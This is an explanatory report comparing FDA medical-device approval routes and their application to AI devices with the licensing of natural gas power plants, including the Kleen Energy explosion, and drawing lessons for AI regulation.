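| Premarket approval | Pacemaker, heart valve | Trials in patients and a review of manufacturing | 180 days by law, often a year or more in all | 1% |

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published these shares in 2009. It had counted more than 50,000 devices that makers listed with the FDA between 2003 and 2007. The total times are approximate because the FDA stops its review clock while a maker answers questions.

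The 510(k) route takes its name from a section of the law. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the American market, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent". The FDA checks that the two have the same intended use, and clears the new device if they also have the same technology. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Only around one application in ten includes data from patients. The same auditors found that the FDA cleared 90 percent of the 13,199 applications it reviewed for Class I and II devices in those five years.

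Clearing a device because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called its predicate, makes sense for a syringe with a slightly different plunger, where a trial would waste money and laboratory tests reveal nearly everything that matters. But Congress let devices from before 1976 stay on the market, and makers could use them as predicates. A new device can therefore be cleared as equivalent to a predicate whose own safety was never established. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the 510(k) process could not establish that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

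A device with no predicate used to fall into Class III automatically, even if it posed little risk. Under the De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997, a maker can ask the FDA to put such a device in Class I or II instead. The FDA then writes requirements for the new type, and other makers can later use the device as a predicate.

Premarket approval is the only one of the four routes that resembles drug approval, but the law requires only "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which in practice has meant weaker evidence than for drugs. *Strength of Study Evidence Examined by the FDA in Premarket Approval of Cardiovascular Devices* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) examined 123 studies behind 78 approvals. Only 27 percent of the studies were randomised trials, and 65 percent of the approvals relied on a single study. Some of this weakness is hard to avoid, because a surgeon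 can see which valve she is putting in, and a sham operation is riskier for the patient than a sugar pill.

FDA officials say "cleared" for 510(k) devices and "approved" only for premarket approval. "Authorised" covers every route that involves a review.

### How a chain of predicates drifts

A hip implant has a ball that turns inside a cup. Suppose one maker tests a 28-millimetre ball in patients. A second maker gets clearance for a ball 10 percent wider by comparing it with the first, a third does the same with a ball 10 percent wider than the second, and so on. The fifth successor is 45 millimetres across, 61 percent wider than the ball tested in patients. Each application described only a small change, and no reviewer had to compare the last ball with the first. Real devices can diverge from the tested one faster, because makers may also change the materials and cite several earlier devices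 as predicates at once.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the ASR XL hip in the United States in 2005. It had a large metal ball in a shallow metal cup, whereas most hip implants had a plastic lining. The FDA cleared it without a trial in patients. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predicates, the earlier devices to which it was judged substantially equivalent, and their predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. Surgeons had largely given up the early metal-on-metal hips by the end of the 1970s.

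As the metal surfaces rubbed together, they shed particles of cobalt and chromium that inflamed and sometimes destroyed the tissue around the joint. The British joint registry, which records hip replacements and repeat operations, showed that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted them in about 93,000 people worldwide. Removing the hip required surgery, whereas patients could stop taking Vioxx.

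The problem went beyond one brand. *Failure Rates of Stemmed Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacements* (Smith et al., 2012) used the same registry to compare several designs. Among younger women, 6.1 percent of metal-on-metal hips with a 46-millimetre ball needed replacing within five years, compared with 1.6 percent of metal-on-plastic hips with a 28-millimetre ball. Among metal-on-metal hips, those with larger balls failed sooner.

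Metal-on-metal hips were always in Class III, but the 1976 law allowed older types of Class III device to use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. For many types, the agency took decades to do so. It did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

Drift also happens after premarket approval, because makers can change an approved device by filing a supplement. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers and similar heart implants between 1979 and 2012. A 2004 supplement covered Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a thinner wire for connecting a defibrillator to the heart, which the company had not tested in patients. The wires tended to break, and Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000.

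### What recalls reveal about the routes

In a device recall, the maker may remove the product, repair it, or send out new software or instructions. The FDA grades recalls by danger, and the most serious grade means that using the device could cause serious injury or death.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 of the most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009. The FDA had cleared 71 percent of the devices through the 510(k) route and 19 percent had gone through premarket approval, while another 7 percent were exempt. Critics of the 510(k) route often cite these figures, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because devices with premarket approval made up only about 1 percent of those on the market.

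Dubin and colleagues (2021) followed 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Makers had recalled 10.7 percent of them. Devices with premarket approval were about 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as 510(k) devices, and about seven times as likely to have a recall of the most serious grade. This comparison is weak evidence about which review works better, because the devices themselves differ in risk. A faulty heart valve is more dangerous than a faulty thermometer, whatever the FDA required beforehand.

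Kadakia and colleagues (2023) looked up the predicates of 510(k) devices that had the most serious grade of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 44 percent had a predicate with such a recall. Devices with a recalled predicate had about 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall compared with other 510(k) devices. Some of this difference is probably due to the type of device, since a risky type will have recalls in every generation. But the law lets a maker use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has formally removed it from the market, and that seems hard to defend.

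The European Union leaves most of these decisions to notified bodies, private organisations that national authorities license and inspect. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which may lose customers if it is too strict. It can also miss fraud if it is too trusting. The German body TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, some 300,000 women had the implants. Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared new heart, bone and nerve devices on both markets. Makers or regulators issued safety alerts or recalls for 27 percent of those that reached Europe first, compared with 14 percent of those that reached the United States first, though European patients did get many useful devices earlier. The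 EU has since passed a stricter law, in force from 2021, which requires more clinical evidence and unannounced audits.

### AI that the FDA already regulates

The FDA has been authorising devices that use AI since the 1990s. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) counts 1,614 on the agency's list as of 4 September 2026. Most work with medical images, for instance by marking a possible stroke on a brain scan so that a radiologist looks at it sooner. More than 96 percent reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7.

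Chains of predicates are therefore common among AI devices too. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped these chains and found that more than a third of cleared AI devices had a predicate without any AI. Comparing a device with its predicate can establish that the two have the same purpose, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model trained at three large hospitals will work at a fourth with different scanners and patients.

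*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined the recall records of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had no published validation in patients.

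Six percent is lower than the 10.7 percent that Dubin and colleagues found, but many of the AI devices were new and had little time to fail. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying, because better testing might have caught faults that appeared within months. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Larger companies also have more customers to notice faults, so their share of recalls may partly reflect wider use.

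### Getting updates approved in advance

A maker normally has to file a new 510(k) application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is tolerable for a hip implant that gets a new coating every few years, but a nuisance for software that its maker could improve every few months by training it on more images.

The FDA lets device makers get updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the original application, the maker describes its future updates and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the updates without applying again. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, before it had clear authority to do so, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled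 Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the practice into law in December 2022.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In its clearance tests, the software found 90 percent of them. The company wants to retrain it every year, so it submits a plan with the three parts that FDA guidance calls for.

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | It will retrain the software on new images to catch more collapsed lungs, and extend it to two more brands of X-ray machine |
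| Modification protocol | Where new images will come from, which radiologists will label them, how the company will keep test images out of the training set, what score each update must reach, and how hospitals will hear about an update or return to the old version |
| Impact assessment | What could go wrong with each change, for instance better results overall but worse ones on the portable machines used for the sickest patients, and which test would reveal it |

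The protocol should state the size of the test, because the same score can pass or fail depending on how many images were used. Suppose the company promises that the software will find at least 88 percent of collapsed lungs, and that the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval will stay above that figure. A retrained version finds 91 percent. If the company used 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs, the interval runs from about 88.5 to 93.5 percent and the update passes. If it used only 100, the interval runs from about 85 to 97 percent and the update fails. The protocol should also limit how often the company can reuse the same test images, since a company that tries twenty versions on them and releases the best one will probably have picked one that scored well partly by luck.

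A plan cannot expand the device's intended use. If the company wanted its software to read CT scans, or to send results straight to patients, it would have to apply again. The arrangement works because the maker can list the changes beforehand and measure each one, which is much harder with updates to general-purpose models.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Software that flags a collapsed lung gives one of two answers, so a tester can count how often it is wrong. Generative AI produces text, speech or images, and a patient can ask it almost anything and get a different reply each time.

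A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI medical device. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy for device makers, mentions an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model talks to patients, while fixed rules determine their treatment. The FDA may not count a product as generative when the language model makes none of the medical decisions.

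On 18 August 2026, the FDA invited public comment through a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not policy or draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The paper proposes judging the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the device acts. The least independent devices only inform, for instance by estimating someone's risk of heart disease. The next level directs a person to do something, such as go to an emergency department. Above that are devices that act under a clinician's supervision, and then those that act alone. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause.

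In the paper's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on both axes. Advice on changing an insulin dose ranks much higher, though it is also only information. Of two devices that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker can't lower a device's score by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction.

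Since nobody can test every conversation, the FDA suggests examining these devices somewhat as medicine examines doctors, by sampling their competence. The maker would first run large sets of standard tests. These might check whether the device recognises emergencies without sending every patient to hospital, signals uncertainty, resists attempts to lead it off its subject and answers consistently when someone rewords a question. The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, ranging from a rerun of old cases to a randomised trial, depending on the risk. One option in between is to run the device in a clinic with its output hidden from staff.

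Many of these products would use a general-purpose model from another company. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the FDA wants to test the finished device and not the model alone, because instructions, safety filters and screen design all change how the device performs. But the device maker may know little about the model, and the model's developer can change it without warning. The FDA therefore suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. It is unclear why a developer would do this, since medical devices are a small market for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

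The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since its clients would save money, but its point about versions is a good one. However, monitoring has the same weakness here as it had with Vioxx. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations can spot bad advice, but they cannot easily detect a small rise in common illnesses.

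### How business and doctors responded

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, supported the two axes but wanted clear criteria for placing a device on them. It complained that the line between informing and directing is not obvious, so two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warned that sharp boundaries on the grid would tempt makers to design around them instead of reducing the risk. It did not want the grid to become a new classification system that determines which route a device must take.

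The Chamber also objected to the word "competency", which it thought implied a general, human-like ability. It preferred that the FDA test specific tasks within a defined intended use. That approach fits existing device law better and would work for a product that only adjusts insulin, but it would work less well for a device that holds open conversations with patients, the kind of device that prompted the FDA's idea of sampling.

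The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, called for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. This broad position is close to the Chamber's. Groups representing doctors and hospitals have been more specific about who should be responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. These groups have an obvious interest in this, since doctors could otherwise be sued for a machine's error.

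Some of the most widely used AI products fall outside medical-device rules. ChatGPT is not a medical device as long as OpenAI does not offer it for a medical purpose, even if people ask it about their symptoms or depression. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools for health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Some patient advocates and ethicists want the FDA to oversee chatbots regardless of how companies market them.

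### A pilot that lets devices reach patients first

While it collects comments, the FDA is letting a few companies give generative devices to patients without authorisation. Its TEMPO pilot is tied to a Medicare programme that pays for technology to manage chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; the same diseases once established; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety. Devices that could pose a serious risk to patients are not eligible, and a clinician must supervise the treatment.

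The FDA promises not to enforce certain rules against participating companies. They can sell their devices without first getting authorisation, and the agency may also waive rules for experimental devices, including those on informed consent and review by an ethics board. A company that wants to take part may have to provide evidence that its device is adequately safe, a plan for limiting risks, performance goals, and a schedule for reporting harm, perhaps every six months. The FDA expects the company to use the data it collects to apply for authorisation later.

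The FDA announced the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Three more companies had joined by the end of August, according to MedTech Dive, including Cadence, which makes software for managing high blood pressure, and SonderMind, which has an app for anxiety and depression.

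The fourth company, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Patients must speak English, and people with certain conditions cannot take part. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, argues that the existing rules predate generative AI. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, which is a safeguard if the clinician finds out quickly when a call goes badly. The service is still an odd fit for a pilot that excludes serious risks, because depression can end in suicide and a patient may mention suicide for the first time on a call.

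Critics say the companies largely set their own safety limits, including which patients to exclude, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), which appears to summarise a report by the health news site STAT. Supporters answer that there are too few therapists and that a model tested in a trial lasting several years would be obsolete by the end. Both arguments have some force, and the pilot is small enough that it could be a reasonable way to gather evidence. That evidence will be more useful if the companies compare their patients with similar people who did not use the device, but the published terms do not require this.

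The pilot is looser than accelerated approval for drugs, which requires drug makers to show at least an effect on a surrogate measure before selling. The Next Web's *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device* points out that the FDA has not specified what happens to a device, or to the patients using it, if the data are inconclusive.

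## How a natural gas power plant is licensed, built and started

Officials have to decide whether to license a power plant based only on its plans, whereas the FDA usually judges a finished product. Other people then check the plant's parts as contractors build and start it.

In a large combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine, which works much like a jet engine, drives one generator, and its hot exhaust makes steam to drive another. The owner of such a plant in California must comply with at least eight sets of rules. No single agency certifies that the finished plant is safe, although California calls its licence a "certification".

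| Step | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siting licence | California's legislature and Energy Commission | The Commission and its staff | The owner may not build |
| Air permit | Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the local air district | The air district, though the EPA can step in | The owner may not build, and pays fines if the running plant pollutes too much |
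| Boilers, pressure vessels and pipes | The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose codes states turn into law | An inspector who does not work for the manufacturer, then the state | The owner may not put the equipment into service |
| Fire and combustion | The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private standards body | Local fire officials where the code is law, otherwise the owner and its insurer | Officials can delay the opening where the code is law |
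| Commissioning | The turbine maker, the owner and the contractor, by contract | The same companies | The contractor fixes the fault, and the owner may lose its warranty |
| Worker safety | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or in California a state agency | Government inspectors, often after a complaint or an accident | Fines and orders to correct the hazard |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer's engineers | A higher premium, or no cover |
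| Grid reliability | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), with federal approval | NERC's regional bodies | Fines and orders to correct the fault |

### The licence and the air permit

The California Energy Commission has exclusive authority over plants that make electricity from heat and produce 50 megawatts or more, according to its *Operational Natural Gas-Fired Facilities*. If a plant of 50 to 100 megawatts would do no substantial environmental harm, the company planning it can ask for an exemption and get local permits instead. The commission's licence also covers what the plant depends on, including gas pipelines, water lines, access roads and the power line to the grid, according to *California State Plant Commissioning Process*, a page in OpenEI's public energy database.

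The company files an application describing the plant's design and likely effects on the surroundings. The California Energy Commission appoints two of its five members to handle the case, while its staff hold public workshops and publish a preliminary assessment. After 30 days of public comment, the staff issue a final assessment with the conditions they want in the licence. The two commissioners then hold trial-like hearings with sworn testimony and cross-examination. They publish a proposed decision, take comments for another 30 days, and send it to all five commissioners, who can accept, reject or change it. State law, as reproduced by LegalFix, allows 12 months for a gas plant application unless the Commission and the company agree to a longer period.

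In these hearings, the Commission's staff have the same legal standing as the company and the plant's opponents. None of them may discuss the substance of the case with the commissioners off the record. Drug companies, by contrast, meet privately with FDA reviewers several times while planning their trials. The California procedure is slower and more adversarial, but it lets neighbours question the company's experts, who testify under oath.

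The evidence at this stage is all plans and predictions, so the Commission relies heavily on the licence's conditions. It also checks later that the owner obeys them, as the California Energy Commission's *Overseeing Energy Infrastructure* (2019) explains. An owner who wants to change the plant must go back to the Commission. For example, the owner of a plant licensed in 2003 needed a licence amendment before installing better turbine parts that would add 54 megawatts in hot weather, according to *SCH Number 2025120001* in CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews.

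The federal Clean Air Act requires a separate permit before construction. Where the air is clean, the company has to use the best available pollution controls and show by computer modelling that the plant will not push pollution above national limits. Where the air is bad, the company has to meet stricter emission limits and usually pay for cuts elsewhere. In California, the local air district does this analysis and passes its conditions to the Energy Commission. Once the plant runs, instruments in the chimney measure nitrogen oxides continuously. This makes air pollution fairly easy to regulate, because officials can set a numerical limit in the permit and check every hour whether the plant has exceeded it.

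### Codes for boilers and flames

The rules for boilers are older than those for drugs. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law, other states wrote conflicting ones, and ASME, an association of engineers, produced a common code about a decade later. Among other things, the code specifies how thick the steel must be, how to make a weld and how large the safety valves must be. For the final test, the manufacturer fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure to one and a half times the maximum working pressure. An independent inspector, often an insurance company's employee, watches. Water hardly compresses, so a weld that bursts releases little energy. A separate ASME code, B31.1, covers the plant's pipes.

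NFPA 85, the combustion code, deals mainly with unburned gas. If a turbine fails to light, gas can collect in the exhaust duct and explode at the next attempt. The code therefore requires operators to blow at least five times the duct's volume of fresh air through the duct before they light the turbine. They must also have equipment that cuts off the fuel if the flame goes out.

If the fresh air mixes perfectly with the gas in the duct, five air changes leave e⁻⁵ of the gas, or about 0.7 percent. Methane cannot explode in air at concentrations below about 4.4 percent, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Urgent Recommendations* of 2010, so five changes would bring even a duct full of pure methane well below that limit. Real air mixes less evenly, which is one reason for the wide margin.

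NFPA 850 covers fire protection for the whole plant, including the distance between buildings. It is a recommended practice, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that it was voluntary everywhere. NFPA has no enforcement power, so even its codes that are written as requirements become law only where a state or locality adopts them.

### Commissioning, insurers and worker safety

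During commissioning, workers test the controls, clean the pipes, spin the turbine without fuel, light it for the first time, connect it to the grid and gradually raise its output. The plant must then pass tests of its power, efficiency and emissions, and usually run for some days without a breakdown, before the owner accepts it from the contractor.

Private contracts govern most of this work. New fuel pipes contain rust and bits of metal from welding that could wreck the turbine, so the turbine's maker sets a cleanliness standard as a condition of its warranty. Workers blow gas or air through the pipe at a wooden or metal target and count the dents left by debris. The standard is strict because turbines are expensive, but it is meant to protect the turbine, not the people cleaning the pipe.

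An insurer has reason to care about the whole plant because it may have to pay to replace it. FM Global, a large industrial insurer, publishes engineering guidance and sends its own engineers to inspect customers' sites. Lenders seldom finance an uninsured plant, so an insurer can stop a project by refusing to cover it. But insurers can compete for customers by being lenient, and their guidance is not legally binding.

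OSHA writes safety rules for employers, inspects some workplaces and fines violators, but it has no role in approving the plant. Where it has no specific rule, it can use the "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

### The exemption for gas burned as fuel

OSHA's process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, may not cover the gas that a power plant burns. The rule requires companies with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas in one place to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures, train workers and review safety before they start new equipment. But the text in omb.report's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* exempts hydrocarbon fuels "used solely for workplace consumption as a fuel", unless the fuel is part of a process containing another highly hazardous chemical that the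 rule covers.

In a letter to one company, OSHA (1992) said the rule did not cover a glass furnace, even with more than 10,000 pounds of fuel on site. In a letter to another, OSHA (1993) said the rule does cover a gas boiler that heats a chemical process already under the rule, however little gas the boiler contains. A refinery's boiler may therefore be covered, while the much larger gas supply of a plant that only makes electricity is usually exempt. Some power plants store ammonia to clean their exhaust, and the rule covers that part of the plant if it holds enough concentrated ammonia.

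The EPA's accident-prevention rule, the Risk Management Program, has an even simpler exclusion. The rule does not cover a flammable substance "when the substance is used as a fuel", as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 68.126*. Congress created this exclusion in a 1999 law, according to the EPA's *Is methane generated on site and used for fuel*. The agency has no formal definition of fuel, but its *Definition of Fuel* describes fuel as a material that people burn to produce heat or power, and says the agency looks to OSHA's decisions on how far the exclusion goes.

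So both rules exempt nearly all the gas at an ordinary gas plant. The exemption makes sense for a workshop with a propane heater, but it depends on what the gas is for and hardly at all on how much there is. Regulating drugs by intended use has the same weakness, because people can use a product for something other than its intended purpose.

### The explosion at Kleen Energy

On Sunday, February 7, 2010, contractors were cleaning the fuel pipes at Kleen Energy's nearly finished 620-megawatt combined-cycle plant in Middletown, Connecticut. They used a "gas blow", forcing natural gas through the pipes at about 650 pounds per square inch and releasing it, along with the debris, into the open air.

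According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the crew had no safety meeting that morning about the dangers of gas blows and did not go through the written procedure. Over about four hours they did 15 blows through open pipes less than 20 feet above the ground, next to the main building. The last pipe pointed roughly sideways into a space between two large boilers, where the gas could not easily disperse. Managers had kept unnecessary workers out of the area just outside the building and had tried to remove anything there that could start a fire. But inside the building, the electricity was on, welders were working and diesel heaters were running.

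About 150 people were on the site. More than 50 of them were in the building, but only about 15 of those were involved in the cleaning. Some contractors had been told to leave during the blows and others to keep working, and a few people left on their own because the smell of gas alarmed them. In the ten minutes before the explosion, about 480,000 cubic feet of gas escaped. At about 11:15, a spark or flame ignited the gas. The explosion killed six workers, all inside the building, and injured at least 50 people. Five of the dead had been working on the gas blow.

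Much of this gas was unnecessary even for cleaning. Engineers compare the momentum of the cleaning gas with that of gas flowing in normal operation. If the ratio is above 1, the cleaning gas should remove anything that normal operation could later dislodge. Siemens, which supplied the turbines, recommended a ratio of 2 but set no clear upper limit. The Board estimated that the ratio was about 10 where the gas entered the pipes and rose above 50 nearer the vent.

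The crew also did not need natural gas to clean the pipes. Compressed air, nitrogen and "pigs" (plugs that air pushes through the pipe) work as well. The Board could not identify any situation in which a gas blow was necessary. Siemens had advised that either air or gas was acceptable. In the Board's April 2010 survey of plant operators, half used other methods at least some of the time, but gas was still the most common choice.

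The industry had earlier warnings. In 2001, gas caught fire during a gas blow in Lorain, Ohio, and sent up a flame 30 to 40 feet high. In 2003, gas exploded at a Calpine plant in Fairfield, California, breaking windows a quarter of a mile away and throwing debris over the heads of seven people who were watching, including someone from the local fire department. Calpine's investigators noted that some of its other plants already used only compressed air. After an accident at a meat factory, the Board urged changes to the National Fuel Gas Code three days before the Kleen explosion, according to Power Magazine's *CSB Identifies Cause of Conn. Gas Plant Explosion*.

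Those changes would not have applied to Kleen, because the code exempted power plants. The Board reviewed the rules that might have stopped the gas blow and found a similar gap in each.

| Rule or guidance | Why it did not prevent the gas blow |
|---|---|
| National Fuel Gas Code (NFPA 54), which Connecticut had adopted | It exempted power plants, and any pipe above 125 pounds per square inch |
| NFPA 850, on fire protection at power plants | It was voluntary, and did not deal with cleaning fuel pipes |
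| NFPA 37, on installing gas turbines | NFPA thought it applied only to pipes beyond the last valve before the turbine |
| ASME B31.1, on power plant pipes | It mentioned cleaning with air or steam but did not forbid natural gas |
| OSHA's standard for power generation | It covered operation and maintenance, and the plant was still under construction |
| OSHA's process-safety rule | It exempted gas intended as fuel |
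| FM Global's guidance | It allowed fuel gas only at half a pound per square inch or less, but was not law |

The process-safety rule had a second gap, because its 10,000-pound threshold counted only the gas held at one time. The Board's preliminary analysis was that the pipes never held that much at once, so the plant would probably have fallen below the threshold anyway, even though more than 80,000 pounds of gas (about two million cubic feet) went through them that morning.

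A commission appointed by Connecticut's governor found that many agencies had regulated the construction project heavily, but none had regulated the cleaning of the gas pipe. The danger lasted for a few days between construction and operation, and none of the agencies' rules covered that period. An approval system for AI that started at release could leave a similar gap, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

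### Fines, a new code and a rule OSHA never wrote

OSHA could still penalize the companies under existing law. It cited 17 of them for about 370 violations and proposed $16.6 million in fines, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments OSHA proposes $16.6 million in fines*. The largest proposed fines were $8.3 million for O&G Industries, the general contractor; $6.7 million for Keystone, which was in charge of the pipes and oversaw the gas blow; and $896,000 for Bluewater, the commissioning contractor. OSHA accused the three of venting gas too close to structures without stopping welding or clearing the building.

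The government agreed to deals that could cancel as much as 88 percent of the fines against the companies it held responsible, the Hartford Courant reported in 2014. According to Fox Business' *Massachusetts firm cited in deadly Connecticut energy plant blast*, Keystone's settlement required it to pay at least $250,000 over seven years, less than 4 percent of the proposed fine, and the company was paying that minimum. Fines reduced this much are a weak deterrent when a delayed opening can cost a plant's owner far more.

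The rules changed faster outside OSHA. In June 2010 the Chemical Safety Board, which can only recommend changes, sent 18 urgent recommendations to OSHA, standards bodies, turbine makers and Connecticut. NFPA wrote a new code, NFPA 56, and published a provisional version after 24 weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Commends National Fire Protection Association for Expedited Development* (2013). The code forbids cleaning the inside of pipes with flammable gas, recommends using air, steam, water or inert gas instead, and requires written procedures and training. Connecticut banned gas blows at power plants in July 2011, and Moure-Eraso (2011), then the Board's chairman, wrote to the governor that he hoped the state would set an example.

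The Courant found that no other state had followed by early 2014. But ISHN's *Unsafe method killed six workers at Kleen Energy plant in Conn* (2014) reports that the International Code Council, whose model codes many states and cities adopt, had by then added a ban to its fire and fuel gas codes. The ban should have become binding in more places as states and cities adopted the newer editions.

OSHA never wrote a rule. In April 2021 it was still telling the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it would rely on NFPA 56 and a warning letter to support citations under the general duty clause. The Board then closed its recommendation as "unacceptable", according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). OSHA's approach has some logic, because an employer can hardly claim not to have recognised a hazard that an industry code describes. But OSHA can use the clause only after finding the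 hazard, which in practice may mean after an explosion.

General Electric may have done as much as any government to discourage gas blows. After the explosion, it forbade its employees to be on site while a customer carried out a gas blow, unless senior managers approved an exception. This was a serious inconvenience for the many customers who need the turbine maker's engineers during commissioning. General Electric expected to supply 63 percent of the turbines for plants opening between 2010 and 2015 whose owners had chosen a supplier.

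### How nuclear licensing differs

A single agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), oversees the safety of a nuclear plant from design to shutdown. A company that wants to build a plant must analyse how it would behave in a long list of accidents, including ones in which safety equipment fails, and the NRC reviews the analysis before it allows construction. The company may not load fuel until the NRC is satisfied that it built the plant as promised. The NRC also licenses the plant's control-room operators and keeps inspectors at every operating plant. This takes a long time. The owners of the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The first of the two reactors entered commercial service in 2023. Construction problems caused most of the delay after 2012.

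David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented this as a call for regulation. But in the passages quoted in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson recommends that companies use several layers of safeguards and careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. A company could do that without a licence. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aeroplanes, certification of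 models before release, and criminal penalties for releasing one without it (Khanna, 2026).

### Why gas plants get lighter rules, and whether AI qualifies

Gas plants can do without a regulator like the NRC partly because engineers understand them so well. Engineers can calculate when methane will explode and how much air will clear a duct, and the answers are the same at every plant. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay on a forum for AI safety research, engineers of highly reliable systems normally know from the start what the system should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will face. They also have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts.

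General-purpose AI meets none of these conditions well, since even its developers cannot predict what a model will do when a user gives it an unusual task. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer notes that industrial safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MIRI campaigns against building superhuman AI, but this point does not depend on its wider views.

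The essay also shows how a lack of data affects a risk estimate. According to the essay, a well-run refinery will routinely accept, from one source, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death. For AI, the essay uses a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. By the essay's own account, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers a single hazard in a single year and the second covers a whole field. A regulator could put the refinery figure in a permit and check it against records of past accidents, but the AI figure can't be checked that way because it is a measure of opinion.

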